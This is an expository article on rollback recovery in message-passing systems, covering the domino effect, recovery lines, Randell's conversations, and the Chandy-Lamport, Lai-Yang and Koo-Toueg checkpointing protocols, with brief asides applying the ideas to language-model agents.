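# The domino effect and consistent global checkpoints: rolling back one process, or one AI agent, among several

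## Processes, messages, checkpoints and consistent global states

Rollback recovery lets a computation survive errors. A program saves copies of its state as it runs, and when something goes wrong, it returns to a saved copy and continues from there. This is simple for a single program. But when several programs exchange messages, returning one to an earlier state can leave the others with information that the restored program has not yet sent, according to its own state. The same problem arises when AI agents read each other's outputs.

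An ordering program P asks a pricing program Q for the price of a part, Q replies 40 euros, and P writes an order at that price. Q then crashes and restarts from a copy of its state saved before the question arrived. P now holds a reply that Q's restored state has no record of sending. If the price list has changed in the meantime, Q may reply 45 euros the next time. The usual remedy is to roll P back as well, to a state from before it received the reply. But P may have sent messages after that earlier state, and their receivers now have the same problem. The domino effect is this spread of rollbacks from process to process, in the worst case back to the start.

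### The model

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) describes a process as a sequence of events. The modeller chooses what counts as an event, such as the execution of a whole subprogram or of a single machine instruction. Sending or receiving a message is also an event. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport) adds states to this description, defining a process by a set of possible states, an initial state and a set of events. Each event may change the state of the process and of at most one channel. The state of a channel is the sequence of messages sent along it but not yet received. A global state combines the states of all processes and channels. The processes share neither a clock nor memory, and each can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives, so nobody can simply copy the whole system at one instant.

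*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, sets out the other parts of the model that recovery needs. A fixed number of processes communicate only through messages. Under the *fail-stop* model, a process fails by stopping and loses whatever it held in volatile memory. Each process can save checkpoints, which are copies of its own state, on *stable storage*, which survives every failure the system has to tolerate. If the system has to tolerate only one failure at a time, the memory of another process can serve as stable storage. A local disk is enough for any number of transient failures, but if a machine may never come back, the storage must be outside it, such as in a replicated file system.

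In the simplest arrangement, each process decides for itself when to take a checkpoint, so it can wait until it has little state to save. This makes recovery harder, because it requires finding checkpoints that are consistent with each other.

The processes also interact with the outside world, which includes users, printers and bank accounts. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Elnozahy and colleagues model the outside world as one more process, which never fails, maintains no state, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. Before sending anything to the outside world, the system must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sends. The outside world may also be unable to repeat an input, so a common precaution is to save each input on stable storage before the program processes it.

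An agent built on a language model fits this description fairly well. Chandy and Lamport define a process by its states, a starting state and events, and leave its internal workings open. An agent's state is whatever its next step depends on: its context (the text the model reads before producing its next output), any memory it keeps between sessions, and the files in its workspace. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so they need no checkpoint. Reading another agent's output is a receive event. Calling a tool is a send event and getting the result is a receive event, so the software that runs the tool is also a process. The words "only through messages" fit agents least well, because two agents that edit the same file influence each other in a way that the recovery system may not detect.

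### Which events can have influenced which

To work out whom a rollback affects, one has to know what could have influenced what. Clocks are a poor guide to this, since the clocks of separate machines never agree perfectly. Lamport therefore defined an order that does without them. Event a *happened before* event b, written a → b, if one of these holds:

- a and b belong to the same process and a comes first;
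- a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message;
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b, so that a → c and c → b for some event c.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, even if they occurred an hour apart by the clock. Lamport explains a → b as meaning that a can causally affect b. Q's reading of the price list happened before P's order. Whatever Q did after sending its answer is concurrent with the order, unless another message connects them.

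The happened-before relation captures possible influence. It places every event in a process before all the later ones in that process, whether or not they made any use of it, so it overstates real influence. For recovery, overstating influence is safer than understating it. In *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (1978), Randell, Lee and Treleaven likewise recommended assuming that, without known constraints, information has flowed unless one can establish that it has not. They made an exception for a receiver that does not rely on a message's accuracy, such as a process that merely monitors another's progress. It can keep the message even if the sender later revokes it. The system then needs some way to tell such messages apart, usually an explicit label.

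### Orphans and messages in transit

Processes P and Q can be drawn as two horizontal lines, P above Q, with time running from left to right. An arrow sloping down from P to Q is a request, and a later arrow sloping up from Q to P is the answer. Three points are marked on P's line: P0 before P sends the request, P1 after P sends it but before the answer arrives, and P2 after the answer arrives. Two are marked on Q's line, Q1 before the request arrives and Q2 after Q sends the answer. Joining a point on P's line to a point on Q's line gives a *cut*. Everything to the left of the cut belongs to the global state, and everything to the right has not happened yet.

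An arrow that crosses the cut from left to right is an *in-transit message*, which is recorded in the state as sent but not as received. An arrow that crosses from right to left is an *orphan message*, which is recorded as received but not as sent. A global state is *consistent* if it contains no orphan messages. The two lines allow six combinations.

| P at | Q at | Request | Answer | Consistent? |
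|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Q1 | not yet sent | not yet sent | yes |
| P1 | Q1 | in transit | not yet sent | yes |
| P2 | Q1 | in transit | orphan | no |
| P0 | Q2 | orphan | in transit | no |
| P1 | Q2 | delivered | in transit | yes |
| P2 | Q2 | delivered | delivered | yes |

The crash in the opening example leaves the system at P2 and Q1. No run of the two programs can reach that combination, however slow the network, because P cannot receive an answer before Q sends it. Chandy and Lamport state the condition that the number of messages received along any channel can never exceed the number sent. At P2 and Q1, P has received one message from Q, but Q has sent none.

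The happened-before relation gives another way to define consistency. A cut is consistent exactly when, for each event it contains, it also contains every event that happened before that event. Within one process this always holds, because the cut includes everything up to the chosen point. Between processes, the cut must include the sending of every message whose receipt it includes, which is the ban on orphans. Together these two conditions also cover chains of events that run through several processes. A consistent global state is therefore also called a *consistent cut*.

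A consistent state need not be one the system was ever in. Q may already have been working on the request when P saved P1, in which case the two processes were never in states P1 and Q1 at the same time. They could have been if the network had been slower. Elnozahy and colleagues consider that sufficient, provided the state also agrees with whatever the system has exchanged with the outside world.

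In-transit messages are therefore possible, but recovery can lose them. Suppose recovery restores P1 and Q1. P's state includes sending the request, so P will not send it again, but Q's state does not include receiving it. Unless something delivers the request again, P waits indefinitely for a reply. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that whether the recovery system must intervene depends on whether the programs were written for a reliable network. If they were, the system must keep the message and deliver it to the restored receiver, and it must also hide from the sender the timeout that ordinary communication software would report. Programs written for an unreliable network must already handle lost messages, so they can handle those lost in recovery the same way.

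Chandy and Lamport's example of a single token that two processes pass back and forth shows both kinds of damage. If a snapshot records one process, P, while it still holds the token, and the channel just after the token has entered it, the snapshot shows two tokens. If it records the channel before P sends the token and P afterwards, it shows none. If the token were money, an orphan payment would create funds and a lost in-transit payment would destroy them.

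Elnozahy and colleagues use "orphan message" more narrowly, for a message that a failed process cannot guarantee to reproduce because it has lost the record needed for replay. In both usages, the receiver depends on something its sender may never do.

### The recovery line

A *global checkpoint* is a set of checkpoints, one from each process. In an earlier draft of the survey, Elnozahy and colleagues call the set consistent if the checkpoints together form a consistent state. The processes can restart from any consistent global checkpoint, but restarting from the most recent one, called the *recovery line*, loses the least work.

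"The most recent" consistent global checkpoint is a single set. If A and B are consistent global checkpoints, where A is later for process P and B is later for process Q, we can build a new set by taking the later checkpoint for each process. Any message receipt in the new set comes from A or B. Both are consistent, so the sending appears in the same one as the receipt. It also appears in the new set, which is at least as late for every process. The new set is therefore consistent and at least as recent as both A and B, so one consistent global checkpoint is the latest for all processes at once.

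The current state of a process that has not failed can serve as a checkpoint, and if that state lies on the recovery line, the process resumes without rolling back. In the example, suppose Q fails with only Q1 on stable storage, while P has saved P0 and P1 and is now at P2. P2 is inconsistent with Q1, so the recovery line consists of P1 and Q1, and the request has to be delivered again. P would have to roll back to P0 if it had not saved P1, but it could stay at P2 if Q had saved Q2.

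The term predates this definition and once had a stricter meaning. Randell and colleagues required that no information pass between two processes in the set during the interval between the saving of their checkpoints, which rules out in-transit messages as well as orphans. They also required that no process in the set had communicated with one outside it since saving its checkpoint. These conditions meant that the set did not have to include every process in the system, and that the work done since the checkpoints was straightforward to abandon because it had not reached any process outside the set.

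### Crashes and wrong decisions

The reason for rolling back strongly affects how far to go back and what to do afterwards, but it does not affect whether a global state is consistent.

The work lost in a crash was correct, so the goal is to recover as much of it as possible. Q, for example, had worked out the price correctly before its machine stopped. The best recovery line is the latest one, but replaying the messages Q received after its last checkpoint is better still, since it may restore everything up to the crash.

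After a wrong decision, a process must discard even the work it has saved since. Suppose Q misreads the price list at 10:00, saves a checkpoint at 10:05, and somebody notices the mistake at 10:20. If Q had merely crashed at 10:20, it could have restarted from the 10:05 checkpoint and lost fifteen minutes of work. But that checkpoint contains the error, so Q has to return to one from before 10:00. Every process that has received a price Q sent after that earlier checkpoint must also go back, but only to a checkpoint from before the first such price arrived, which may be later than 10:00. The recovery line for this error is the latest consistent global checkpoint in which Q's checkpoint predates the error. It may already have been deleted. Elnozahy and colleagues describe it as common practice to delete everything older than the current recovery line, which is sensible if crashes are the only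 concern.

Replay also becomes doubtful after a wrong decision. Randell and colleagues discussed database systems that reprocess users' saved requests after a rollback so that nobody has to retype them. The technique assumes that those requests neither caused the error nor relied on erroneous messages from the system. This is usually a fair assumption after a crash, but it may be false after a wrong decision. A deterministic program given the same inputs will also make the same mistake again.

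Wrong decisions also tend to be discovered late, whereas a stopped process is easy to notice. Melliar-Smith (1983) contrasted component failures with design errors in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA. A component failure usually affects only that component and a few neighbours, but after a design error a subsystem may do anything, including produce "plausible but subtly misleading results". Incorrect information disrupts later processing and so produces more incorrect information. Melliar-Smith added that in many system failures, test cases had already triggered the fault, but nobody had recognised the resulting error.

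*Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) traces the term "domino effect" to a 1975 paper on tolerating software faults. The 1978 printing of that paper, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), gives its aim as coping with errors caused by remaining design inadequacies, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. Most of the later literature assumes that processes fail by crashing. The survey by Elnozahy and colleagues excludes all failures that do not fit the fail-stop model. It also excludes recovery blocks, the program construct Randell had proposed for returning to a saved state when a result fails a check.

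An agent can crash like any other program, and the crash literature then applies fairly directly. An agent that has misread an instruction or believed a false claim is Randell's case, but it is harder to say which step was the mistake. Melliar-Smith defined a system by the service that somebody has specified for it, and he deliberately excluded systems "capable of determining their own goals and algorithms" because too little was known about them to discuss their reliability. That exclusion matters for identifying the mistake, though not for finding orphans, which depend only on who sent what and when. Even for ordinary programs, Randell and colleagues held that identifying the mistake takes some subjective judgement, because several different changes to a program could have prevented the same failure. The choice among them determines when the state went wrong, and therefore which checkpoints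 are old enough to use.

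## The domino effect and Randell's conversations

The domino effect came out of work on the *recovery block*, a way of structuring a single program to detect software errors and recover from them. *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery* (Horning, Lauer and colleagues, 1974) described such a method, with a mechanism that saves restart information automatically. A year later, Randell asked what happens when several such programs exchange messages.

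### Recovery blocks

A recovery block combines a saved state, a primary routine, an acceptance test and one or more alternates. On entering the block, the process saves its state and runs the primary routine, the programmer's preferred version. It then applies the acceptance test, a logical expression with no side effects. If the result passes, the program continues after the block. If the result fails, or if the routine divides by zero or runs out of time, the process returns to the saved state and tries the next alternate. If no alternates remain, the block fails. If it sits inside a larger recovery block, the process returns to the start of the larger block and tries an alternate there.

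Melliar-Smith gives the example of a sorting program with three routines: quickersort, then quicksort, then bubble sort. The acceptance test checks that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed. It doesn't check that they are still the same numbers, which would take more computation, so a faulty routine that turned 1, 2, 6 into 2, 3, 4 would pass. Alternates can also do less than the primary routine. For example, if a program cannot add an item to a sequence, the last alternates may just leave a valid sequence and warn that the item is lost.

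Copying the entire state at every block would be too slow. Melliar-Smith describes a cache that stores each variable's old value just before the block first changes it, so restoring the saved state only requires writing those values back.

His reliability analysis shows how much depends on the test. Let f be the probability that a section of code produces an error, g the probability that a test misses an error, and M the number of smaller recovery blocks inside each routine. The probability E of an undetected error leaving a block at level i is then roughly

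E(i) = g × (f + M × E(i+1)).

With many levels of nesting, this settles near gf/(1 − gM), provided gM is below 1. The formula does not depend on the number of alternates, as long as there are at least two. The analysis assumes that the routines and tests fail independently, which Melliar-Smith considered unrealistic for some faults. If the same misunderstanding of the task affects every alternate and the test, the recovery block does not help.

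### How one rollback spreads

Recovery blocks suit a process that works alone. When processes interact, a single error can make all of them "lose all their recovery capability", in Randell and Xu's words.

Take two processes, P and Q, which start from checkpoints P0 and Q0 at time 0. They exchange five messages and save two more checkpoints each:

- P sends m1 at 1, receives m2 at 5, saves P1 at 6, sends m3 at 7, receives m4 at 11, saves P2 at 12, sends m5 at 13 and fails at 16.
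- Q receives m1 at 2, saves Q1 at 3, sends m2 at 4, receives m3 at 8, saves Q2 at 9, sends m4 at 10 and receives m5 at 14.

Suppose P fails an acceptance test at time 16. It returns to P2 and runs an alternate, which may send something other than m5, or nothing. Q has already received m5, which is now an orphan message, so Q has to return to Q2, its latest checkpoint from before time 14. That undoes the sending of m4, which P received before saving P2, so P has to roll back further.

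| Process returns to | Message it now has not sent | Receipt still in the other process's state | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (time 12) | m5, sent at 13 | Q received it at 14 | Q returns to Q2 |
| Q2 (time 9) | m4, sent at 10 | P received it at 11 | P returns to P1 |
| P1 (time 6) | m3, sent at 7 | Q received it at 8 | Q returns to Q1 |
| Q1 (time 3) | m2, sent at 4 | P received it at 5 | P returns to P0 |
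| P0 (time 0) | m1, sent at 1 | Q received it at 2 | Q returns to Q0 |
| Q0 (time 0) | none | none | the rollback ends |

Both processes are back at the start, although each had saved a checkpoint within the last seven time units and Q had not failed. If Q had failed at time 16 instead, the same cascade would have begun at Q2 and also returned both processes to the start.

The procedure works for any number of processes:

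1. Restore the failed process to its latest checkpoint or, after a wrong decision, to its latest checkpoint from before the error.
2. Find the orphan messages.
3. Return each receiver to its latest checkpoint from before it received its first orphan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no orphans remain.

The procedure always ends, because processes only move backwards and their initial states contain no received messages. It also never goes back further than necessary. Suppose every process is still at or after its checkpoint on the recovery line, and Q has received an orphan message from P. P's current state does not include sending that message, so P's checkpoint on the recovery line, which is no later, does not include it either. Since the recovery line is consistent, Q's checkpoint on it must come before the receipt. So when Q rolls back to its latest checkpoint before the receipt, it does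 not go back past the recovery line.

### What the domino effect needs

The cascade requires both independent checkpointing and messages that flow in a loop. If P sent messages to Q but Q never sent any back, rolling back Q could not undo anything P had received.

The domino effect also depends on when the processes take their checkpoints. Between Q1 and Q2, Q sends m2 and then receives m3. To undo receiving m3, Q has to return to Q1, which also undoes sending m2, a message P has already received. Likewise, between P1 and P2, P sends m3 and then receives m4. Each rollback therefore undoes an earlier message and causes the next rollback. Finally, the domino effect requires that a restarted process might not resend the same messages. If P were certain to send an identical m5 after restarting, Q could keep the copy it has.

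Saving more often does not necessarily help. Extra checkpoints for Q at 3.5 and P at 6.5 would have left the result unchanged. One extra checkpoint for Q at time 12 would have stopped the cascade at P2, because Q could have returned to a state in which it had sent m4 but not yet received m5.

Shin and Lee (1984), in *Evaluation of Error Recovery Blocks Used for Cooperating Processes*, noted that a process designer can predict neither when processes will interact nor when a recovery line will appear. Memory can therefore fill with largely useless checkpoints. At time 15 in the example, the two processes have stored six checkpoints. The latest four are useless, because rolling back to any of them eventually requires undoing work that the checkpoint includes. The processes can recover only from the two oldest, which look the most dispensable. Neither process can identify the useless checkpoints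 from its own records, because their usefulness depends on when the other process saved checkpoints and sent and received messages.

### How far apart the recovery lines are

Shin and Lee built a probabilistic model to estimate how often independent checkpoints form a recovery line. In the model, processes save checkpoints and interact in pairs at random times. A process has the value 1 if it last saved a checkpoint and 0 if it last interacted. When all values are 1, no process has interacted since its last checkpoint, so the latest checkpoints form a recovery line. The number of states in the model roughly doubles with each added process, reaching 1,025 for ten.

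In a simulation of three processes, each process saved once per unit of time on average, and each pair interacted once per unit. On average, a new recovery line appeared every 2.6 units, and the processes together saved 7.5 checkpoints in between, at most three of which could belong to the new line. When the total number of saves stayed the same but the processes saved at different rates (1.5, 1 and 0.5), the average interval rose to about 3.4 units. Changing which pairs interacted most had little effect.

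The interval grows steeply with the number of processes. Solving the model's equations with all rates equal to 1 gives a mean interval of 1 unit for two processes, 2.5 for three and 10.5 for four. The interval grows partly because each process in a larger group has more partners to interact with.

Shin and Lee measured the interval because it is an upper limit on the *rollback distance*, the amount of time a failure undoes. The actual distance also depends on when errors occur and how soon the tests detect them. The average interval does not limit the average distance, because a failure at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval. With three processes and equal rates, half of all intervals are very short, ending before any interaction, while others are long. By the same equations, the last recovery line is on average about 4.5 units before a failure at a random moment, compared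 with a mean interval of 2.5.

In the model, as in the early, stricter definition of a recovery line, a set of checkpoints is invalid if any interaction lies between them, even one that would only leave a message in transit. This rule lengthens the intervals. The random timing is another simplification. Shin and Lee adopted it mainly because other patterns would be extremely difficult to analyse.

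### Conversations

Randell proposed the *conversation* as a recovery block that several processes share. Each process saves its state when it enters, and the processes may enter at different times. Inside, they may exchange messages only with each other. At the end, each process applies its own acceptance test, and they leave together once all have passed. If any fails, every process returns to the state it saved on entry and tries an alternate.

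The saved states form a recovery line because no message crosses the conversation's boundary. The participants send and receive all of the conversation's messages after entering it, so a rollback undoes both the sending and the receipt of each one. No outside process has received anything from the conversation, so none has to roll back.

In the example, P and Q could hold one conversation from 0 to 6, another from 6 to 12 and a third from 12 onwards. P would save at the same times as before, and Q would save at 6 and 12 instead of 3 and 9. When P failed at 16, both would return to time 12 and lose four units of work instead of sixteen.

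Conversations make fast processes wait for slow ones at every synchronisation, whether or not anything goes wrong. Shin and Lee treat the conversation as a special case of synchronised checkpointing, in which a process that reaches its acceptance test announces that it is ready and then waits for all the others to do the same. If n processes take random times y to reach their tests, and the slowest takes Z, the total time lost is the sum of Z − y over all n. With equal average speeds, their formula gives an average wait per process, as a multiple of the usual interval between tests, of 0.5 for two processes, 0.8 for three and 1.9 for ten.

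The participants must also be known in advance, or a process could not determine whose tests to wait for or which messages to refuse. This is awkward for a process that serves many others. A pricing program that joined a conversation with one customer could not answer another until the conversation ended, unless both customers belonged to the same conversation and waited for each other. Kim devised a more flexible version in 1982. Velardi and Ciciani (1983), in *Recovery Blocks for Communicating Systems*, objected that it required extra messages, because the processes had to update each other's lists of possible causes of a rollback.

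Shin and Lee offered a compromise that avoids waiting for tests. Whenever a process passes its test and saves a checkpoint, it signals every other process to save as well, as soon as that process finishes its current instruction. Shin and Lee call these extra copies *pseudorecovery points*, because no acceptance test precedes them. If a process P makes an error of its own, all the processes can return to the set saved with P's last checkpoint. But if P received the error from another process, that set may already contain it. The processes then have to roll back until every affected process, except the one whose failure triggered this further rollback, has gone back past at least one of its own tested checkpoints. With n processes, each tested checkpoint requires n saved states instead of one, which is wasteful if the processes save often and rarely communicate.

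In 1983, Melliar-Smith called recovery among asynchronous interacting processes "still a major problem area" for recovery blocks. In a retrospective written fifty years after the original paper, Randell and Xu trace the research that followed and present their assessment of its impact as tentative.

### Ordering sends and receives

Processes can avoid the domino effect without waiting for each other if they follow a rule about when to save their state. Russell (1980), in *State Restoration in Systems of Communicating Processes*, studied processes that communicate through lists of messages. He defined three operations: MARK saves a point in a program's execution, RESTORE returns to it, and PURGE discards information no longer needed for recovery. According to Velardi and Ciciani, his rule requires each process to repeat a cycle of a MARK, then any number of receives, then any number of sends.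 A process that has sent something must therefore save its state before it next receives anything. It also keeps a history of the messages it has received, so that after a rollback it can read them again without involving their senders.

To see why this works, suppose P returns to a checkpoint saved at time t. Every send that P undoes happened after t, so if Q received any of those messages, it did so after t. Q returns to its last checkpoint before the first such receipt. Between that checkpoint and the receipt, the rule allows Q to receive messages but not to send any, so every send that Q undoes also happened after t. The same holds for every other process the rollback reaches, so no process returns further than the last checkpoint it saved at or before t.

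The example breaks the rule because both processes send and then receive without saving in between. Swapping their checkpoint times fixes this, so P now saves at 3 and 9, and Q at 6 and 12. When P fails at 16, it returns to 9, which undoes m5. Q returns to 12 and has sent nothing since, so the rollback stops. P reads m4 again from its history. P loses seven time units and Q loses four. The messages and the number of checkpoints are the same as in the original version, where everything was lost.

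The rule also makes it possible to delete old checkpoints. Velardi and Ciciani's procedure finds the earliest of the processes' latest checkpoints. No rollback can take a process back further than the last checkpoint it saved at or before that time, so the process can delete any older ones. In the rearranged example, the earliest is P's, from time 9. P keeps only that checkpoint and Q keeps those from 6 and 12, so three of the six can be deleted. The procedure compares times recorded by different processes, so their clocks must agree well enough.

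A process that follows Russell's rule can't put off saving until it has little state to store. If it alternates between sending and receiving, it has to save once per exchange. It may also have to roll back because of another process's error, which Velardi and Ciciani wanted to prevent. They proposed running an acceptance test on each message before sending it, which stops rollbacks from spreading if the tests are reliable. They conceded that the overhead could be unacceptable when a process sends many messages in a row. In that case, the process can send them untested and check the whole sequence at the last message. An error may then reach other processes before the test finds it, but as long as the process receives nothing while sending the sequence, Russell's rule still limits how far they have to roll back.

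## Coordinated checkpoints and the Chandy-Lamport snapshot

Coordinated checkpointing prevents the domino effect by making the processes save their states together, so that their latest checkpoints always form a recovery line. A conversation also achieves this, but its participants have to wait for each other and refuse messages from outside. Chandy and Lamport's 1985 algorithm avoids both restrictions, recording a consistent global state while the processes keep working and exchanging messages.

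Recording a global state is difficult because the processes share no clock and none of them can see the whole system. Chandy and Lamport compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, which is too wide for a single picture. Several photographers must take pictures at slightly different moments, without making the birds hold still, and the pictures must fit together into a meaningful whole.

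### Two accounts and a transfer

Suppose process P holds 500 euros and process Q holds 300. P sends 100 euros to Q, and an auditor wants to know the total. If the auditor reads P's balance before the transfer leaves and Q's after it arrives, the total is 500 + 400 = 900 euros. If the auditor reads P's balance after the transfer leaves and Q's before it arrives, the total is 400 + 300 = 700. The extra 100 euros in the first total come from an orphan message, and the 100 missing from the second are in transit. Recording the contents of the channel would correct the second total but not the first, because a channel cannot contain a negative amount.

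Chandy and Lamport work out what to record by counting messages. Let n be the number of messages P has sent to Q when P records its state, and m the number Q has received from P when Q records its own. Consistency requires n ≥ m, and the recorded channel state must contain messages m + 1 to n. Q can count m itself, and P can indicate where n falls by sending a special message, a *marker*, immediately after the nth message.

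### The marker rules

Each channel carries messages in one direction, so P and Q have two channels between them. The algorithm has two rules:

- **Sending markers.** After recording its state, a process sends one marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else along that channel.
- **Receiving markers.** If a marker reaches a process that has not yet recorded its state, the process records it immediately and records that channel as empty. If the process has already recorded its state, it records the channel as containing the messages that arrived along it after that recording and before the marker.

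Any process can start the algorithm by recording its state, and several can start at once. The table shows a run in which P starts and Q sends 50 euros to P before the marker arrives.

| Event | P's balance | Q's balance | In transit | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P records its state and sends a marker | 500 | 300 | nothing | P: 500 |
| P sends 100 to Q | 400 | 300 | 100 to Q | |
| Q sends 50 to P | 400 | 250 | 100 to Q, 50 to P | |
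| P receives the 50 | 450 | 250 | 100 to Q | P notes the 50 |
| Q receives the marker, records its state and sends a marker | 450 | 250 | 100 to Q | Q: 250; channel from P: empty |
| Q receives the 100 | 450 | 350 | nothing | |
| P receives the marker | 450 | 350 | nothing | Channel from Q: 50 |

The recorded state is 500 euros at P, 250 at Q and 50 on the way to P, which adds up to the correct total of 800. The transfer of 100 is absent because P sent it after recording its state.

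The algorithm finishes if no marker stays in a channel forever and a path of channels leads from some process that starts the snapshot to every other process. Anyone who wants to inspect the whole state then has to collect the recorded pieces. For recovery, each process can keep its own piece on stable storage, but the processes must confirm that the set is complete before they rely on it.

### Why the snapshot contains no orphans

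Suppose P sends Q a message after recording its state. P has already sent a marker along the same channel. If the channel delivers messages in the order P sent them (*first in, first out*), the marker reaches Q first. Q has therefore recorded its state by the time the message arrives, so that state cannot show the message as received.

The order of delivery also ensures that the record of the channel is complete. Every message P sent before recording its state reaches Q before the marker does, so Q has either received it before recording its own state or added it to the channel's record.

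Both arguments fail if messages and markers can overtake each other. If the 100 euros had reached Q before P's marker, Q would have recorded a balance of 350, and the total would have been 500 + 350 + 50 = 900. If Q's marker had instead overtaken the 50 euros, P would have recorded an empty channel, and the total would have been 750.

### Snapshots without ordered channels

Mattern's *Efficient Algorithms for Distributed Snapshots and Global Virtual Time Approximation* (1993) cites Taylor's result that, without ordered channels, a snapshot algorithm must either be able to delay the program's own actions or attach information to its messages. Hélary's algorithm delays messages. After recording its state, a process sends nothing more to a neighbour until it knows that the neighbour has recorded its own state.

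Lai and Yang (1987), in *On Distributed Snapshots*, attached one bit to each message instead. Every process is white until it records its state and red afterwards, and the bit gives the sender's colour when it sent the message. A white process can record its state at any time, but it must do so before receiving a red message. If a red message carrying the 100 euros arrived while Q was still white, Q would record its balance of 250 before accepting the money. The system must either check the colour before the program acts on the message or be able to reproduce the state from before the message was received.

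Without markers, Q cannot determine which messages belong in the record of the channel. In Lai and Yang's algorithm, each process instead keeps a history of every message it has sent and received. Whoever assembles the snapshot reconstructs each channel's record by taking the messages sent along it and removing those received. The processes can clear these histories after each snapshot, but the histories may still take up a lot of space.

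Mattern found a way to avoid storing them. The messages in transit are exactly the white messages that red processes receive, so a red process can forward a copy of each one to the process that started the snapshot. So that the starting process can tell when it has received the last copy, each process keeps a count of messages sent minus messages received and saves it with its state. The sum of these counts is the number of messages in transit. In the example, P's count is 0 and Q's is 1, so the starting process waits for one copy, the 50-euro transfer.

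A marker also prompts the process that receives it to record its state. In Lai and Yang's algorithm, a process that never receives a red message has to record its state unprompted. Alternatively, the starting process can prompt the others by sending a signal along a tree that connects all the processes. For 1,000 processes, this takes 999 signals, whereas Chandy and Lamport's algorithm would need 999,000 markers if every process had a channel to every other.

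### A state that may never have occurred

The system was never in the state recorded in the example. Q's balance was 250 only after it had sent the 50 euros, and by then P had sent the 100 and no longer had 500. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could still have reached the recorded state from the state in which the algorithm started, and could have gone from the recorded state to the one in which the algorithm finished.

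Their proof reorders the events of the actual run. Call an event prerecording if it happens before its own process records its state, and postrecording if it happens after. Suppose a postrecording event comes immediately before a prerecording one. The two must belong to different processes, since within one process all prerecording events come first. The second event also cannot be the receipt of a message sent in the first, because that message would be an orphan. Neither event affects the other, so swapping them gives another possible run that leads to the same state. Repeating such swaps moves all the prerecording events to the front, and after the last of them the system is in the recorded state.

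In the example, only the two sends need to be swapped. In the actual run, P sent 100 euros and then Q sent 50. If Q had sent first, P would still have had 500, Q would have had 250, and 50 would have been in transit. P could then have sent its 100, and both transfers could have arrived as before, leaving P with 450 and Q with 350.

Lai and Yang give a shorter proof, which delays events instead of swapping them. If the processes took one minute to record their states, the proof delays everything each process did after its own recording by one minute. All the processes are then in their recorded states at the end of the original minute. Messages sent before the sender's recording and received after the receiver's take longer to arrive, and no message arrives before it is sent, because the snapshot contains no orphans.

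This is enough for recovery from a crash because a correct program has to work with any message timing the network allows, and the recorded state could have occurred with one such timing. Continuing from it therefore produces a run that could have happened without the crash. The new run may differ from the lost one. After recovery, P has 500 euros again and may send Q a different amount.

Recovery does not require the old final state to be reachable from the recorded state, but Chandy and Lamport use this reachability to detect *stable properties*, such as deadlock, which remain true once they become true. Any deadlock present when the snapshot starts appears in the recorded state, and if the recorded state shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when the snapshot finishes.

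Outputs to the outside world are harder to reconcile with a recorded state that never occurred. If P printed a receipt for the 100 euros just after sending them, restoring the snapshot would contradict the receipt. A system that relies only on coordinated checkpoints must therefore complete a global checkpoint that includes the transfer before it prints the receipt. Elnozahy and colleagues consider this delay the main disadvantage of coordinated checkpointing.

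### Tentative and permanent checkpoints

Chandy and Lamport's algorithm does not handle a process crashing during the snapshot. Suppose Q replaces its old checkpoint with a new one that includes a message from P, and P crashes before saving a new checkpoint. P has to return to a state from before it sent the message, but Q has already deleted its matching checkpoint.

Koo and Toueg, in *Checkpointing and Rollback-Recovery for Distributed Systems* (1986, with a journal version in 1987), solve this with two kinds of checkpoint. A process can discard a *tentative* checkpoint but cannot undo a *permanent* one. They prove that a protocol able to survive such crashes must have room to store at least two checkpoints, unless processes can save a checkpoint after every message they send and can make the send and the save one indivisible step.

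The protocol has two phases:

1. The initiator saves a tentative checkpoint and asks the other processes concerned to do the same. They reply yes or no.
2. If all the replies are yes, the initiator tells the processes to make their tentative checkpoints permanent and delete the older ones. If any process refuses or crashes before replying, they discard the tentative checkpoints.

Not every process has to save a new checkpoint. Suppose Q starts the protocol and has received messages from P since Q's last checkpoint. If P sent any of those messages after its own last checkpoint, Q's new checkpoint would contain an orphan unless P also saved a new checkpoint. To detect this, each process numbers its messages in increasing order, and Q sends P the number of the last message it has received from P since Q's last checkpoint. P has to save a new checkpoint only if that number is at least as high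 as the number of the first message P has sent Q since P's last checkpoint.

For example, if Q has received message 7 from P, and message 7 was the first that P sent Q after P's last checkpoint, P has to take part. P then sends similar requests to the processes from which it has received messages. If P had saved a checkpoint after sending message 7, it would not need another. A third process, R, does not have to take part just because Q has sent it a message. If R keeps its old checkpoint, that message is merely in transit.

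Koo and Toueg prove that this rule involves as few processes as possible. If any process required to join kept its old checkpoint, the set of checkpoints would be inconsistent. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the participants more loosely, as all processes that have communicated with the initiator, directly or indirectly, since the last checkpoint. Koo and Toueg's comparison of message numbers is narrower because it also depends on the direction of each message.

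A process may not send any of the program's messages between saving a tentative checkpoint and learning the decision, though it can still receive them. Without this rule, P could save its state and then send R a message that R received before saving its own state for the same global checkpoint. Chandy and Lamport prevent this by having P send a marker ahead of the message, whereas Koo and Toueg make P hold the message back.

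If the initiator crashes before announcing its decision, the other processes may have to wait until it restarts. They cannot safely guess the decision, since one process might keep its tentative checkpoint while another discards its own. Koo and Toueg mention that a three-phase protocol would avoid this wait, but with more overhead. An initiator that restarts without having announced a decision can safely discard the tentative checkpoints, because every process that saved one is still waiting.

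### Rolling back without a livelock

A consistent set of checkpoints does not guarantee that recovery will finish. Suppose Q has received message a1 from P, and Q's message b1 is still in transit when P crashes. P returns to its checkpoint, tells Q to roll back, resumes work, sends a2 and receives b1. When Q rolls back, it undoes the sending of b1, so P has to roll back again, which undoes the sending of a2. Meanwhile, Q has restarted, sent b2 and received a2, so it also has to roll back again. That undoes the sending of b2, which P has received after its second restart. The two processes can continue like this forever without another crash. This is a *livelock*, in which processes keep working but make no progress.

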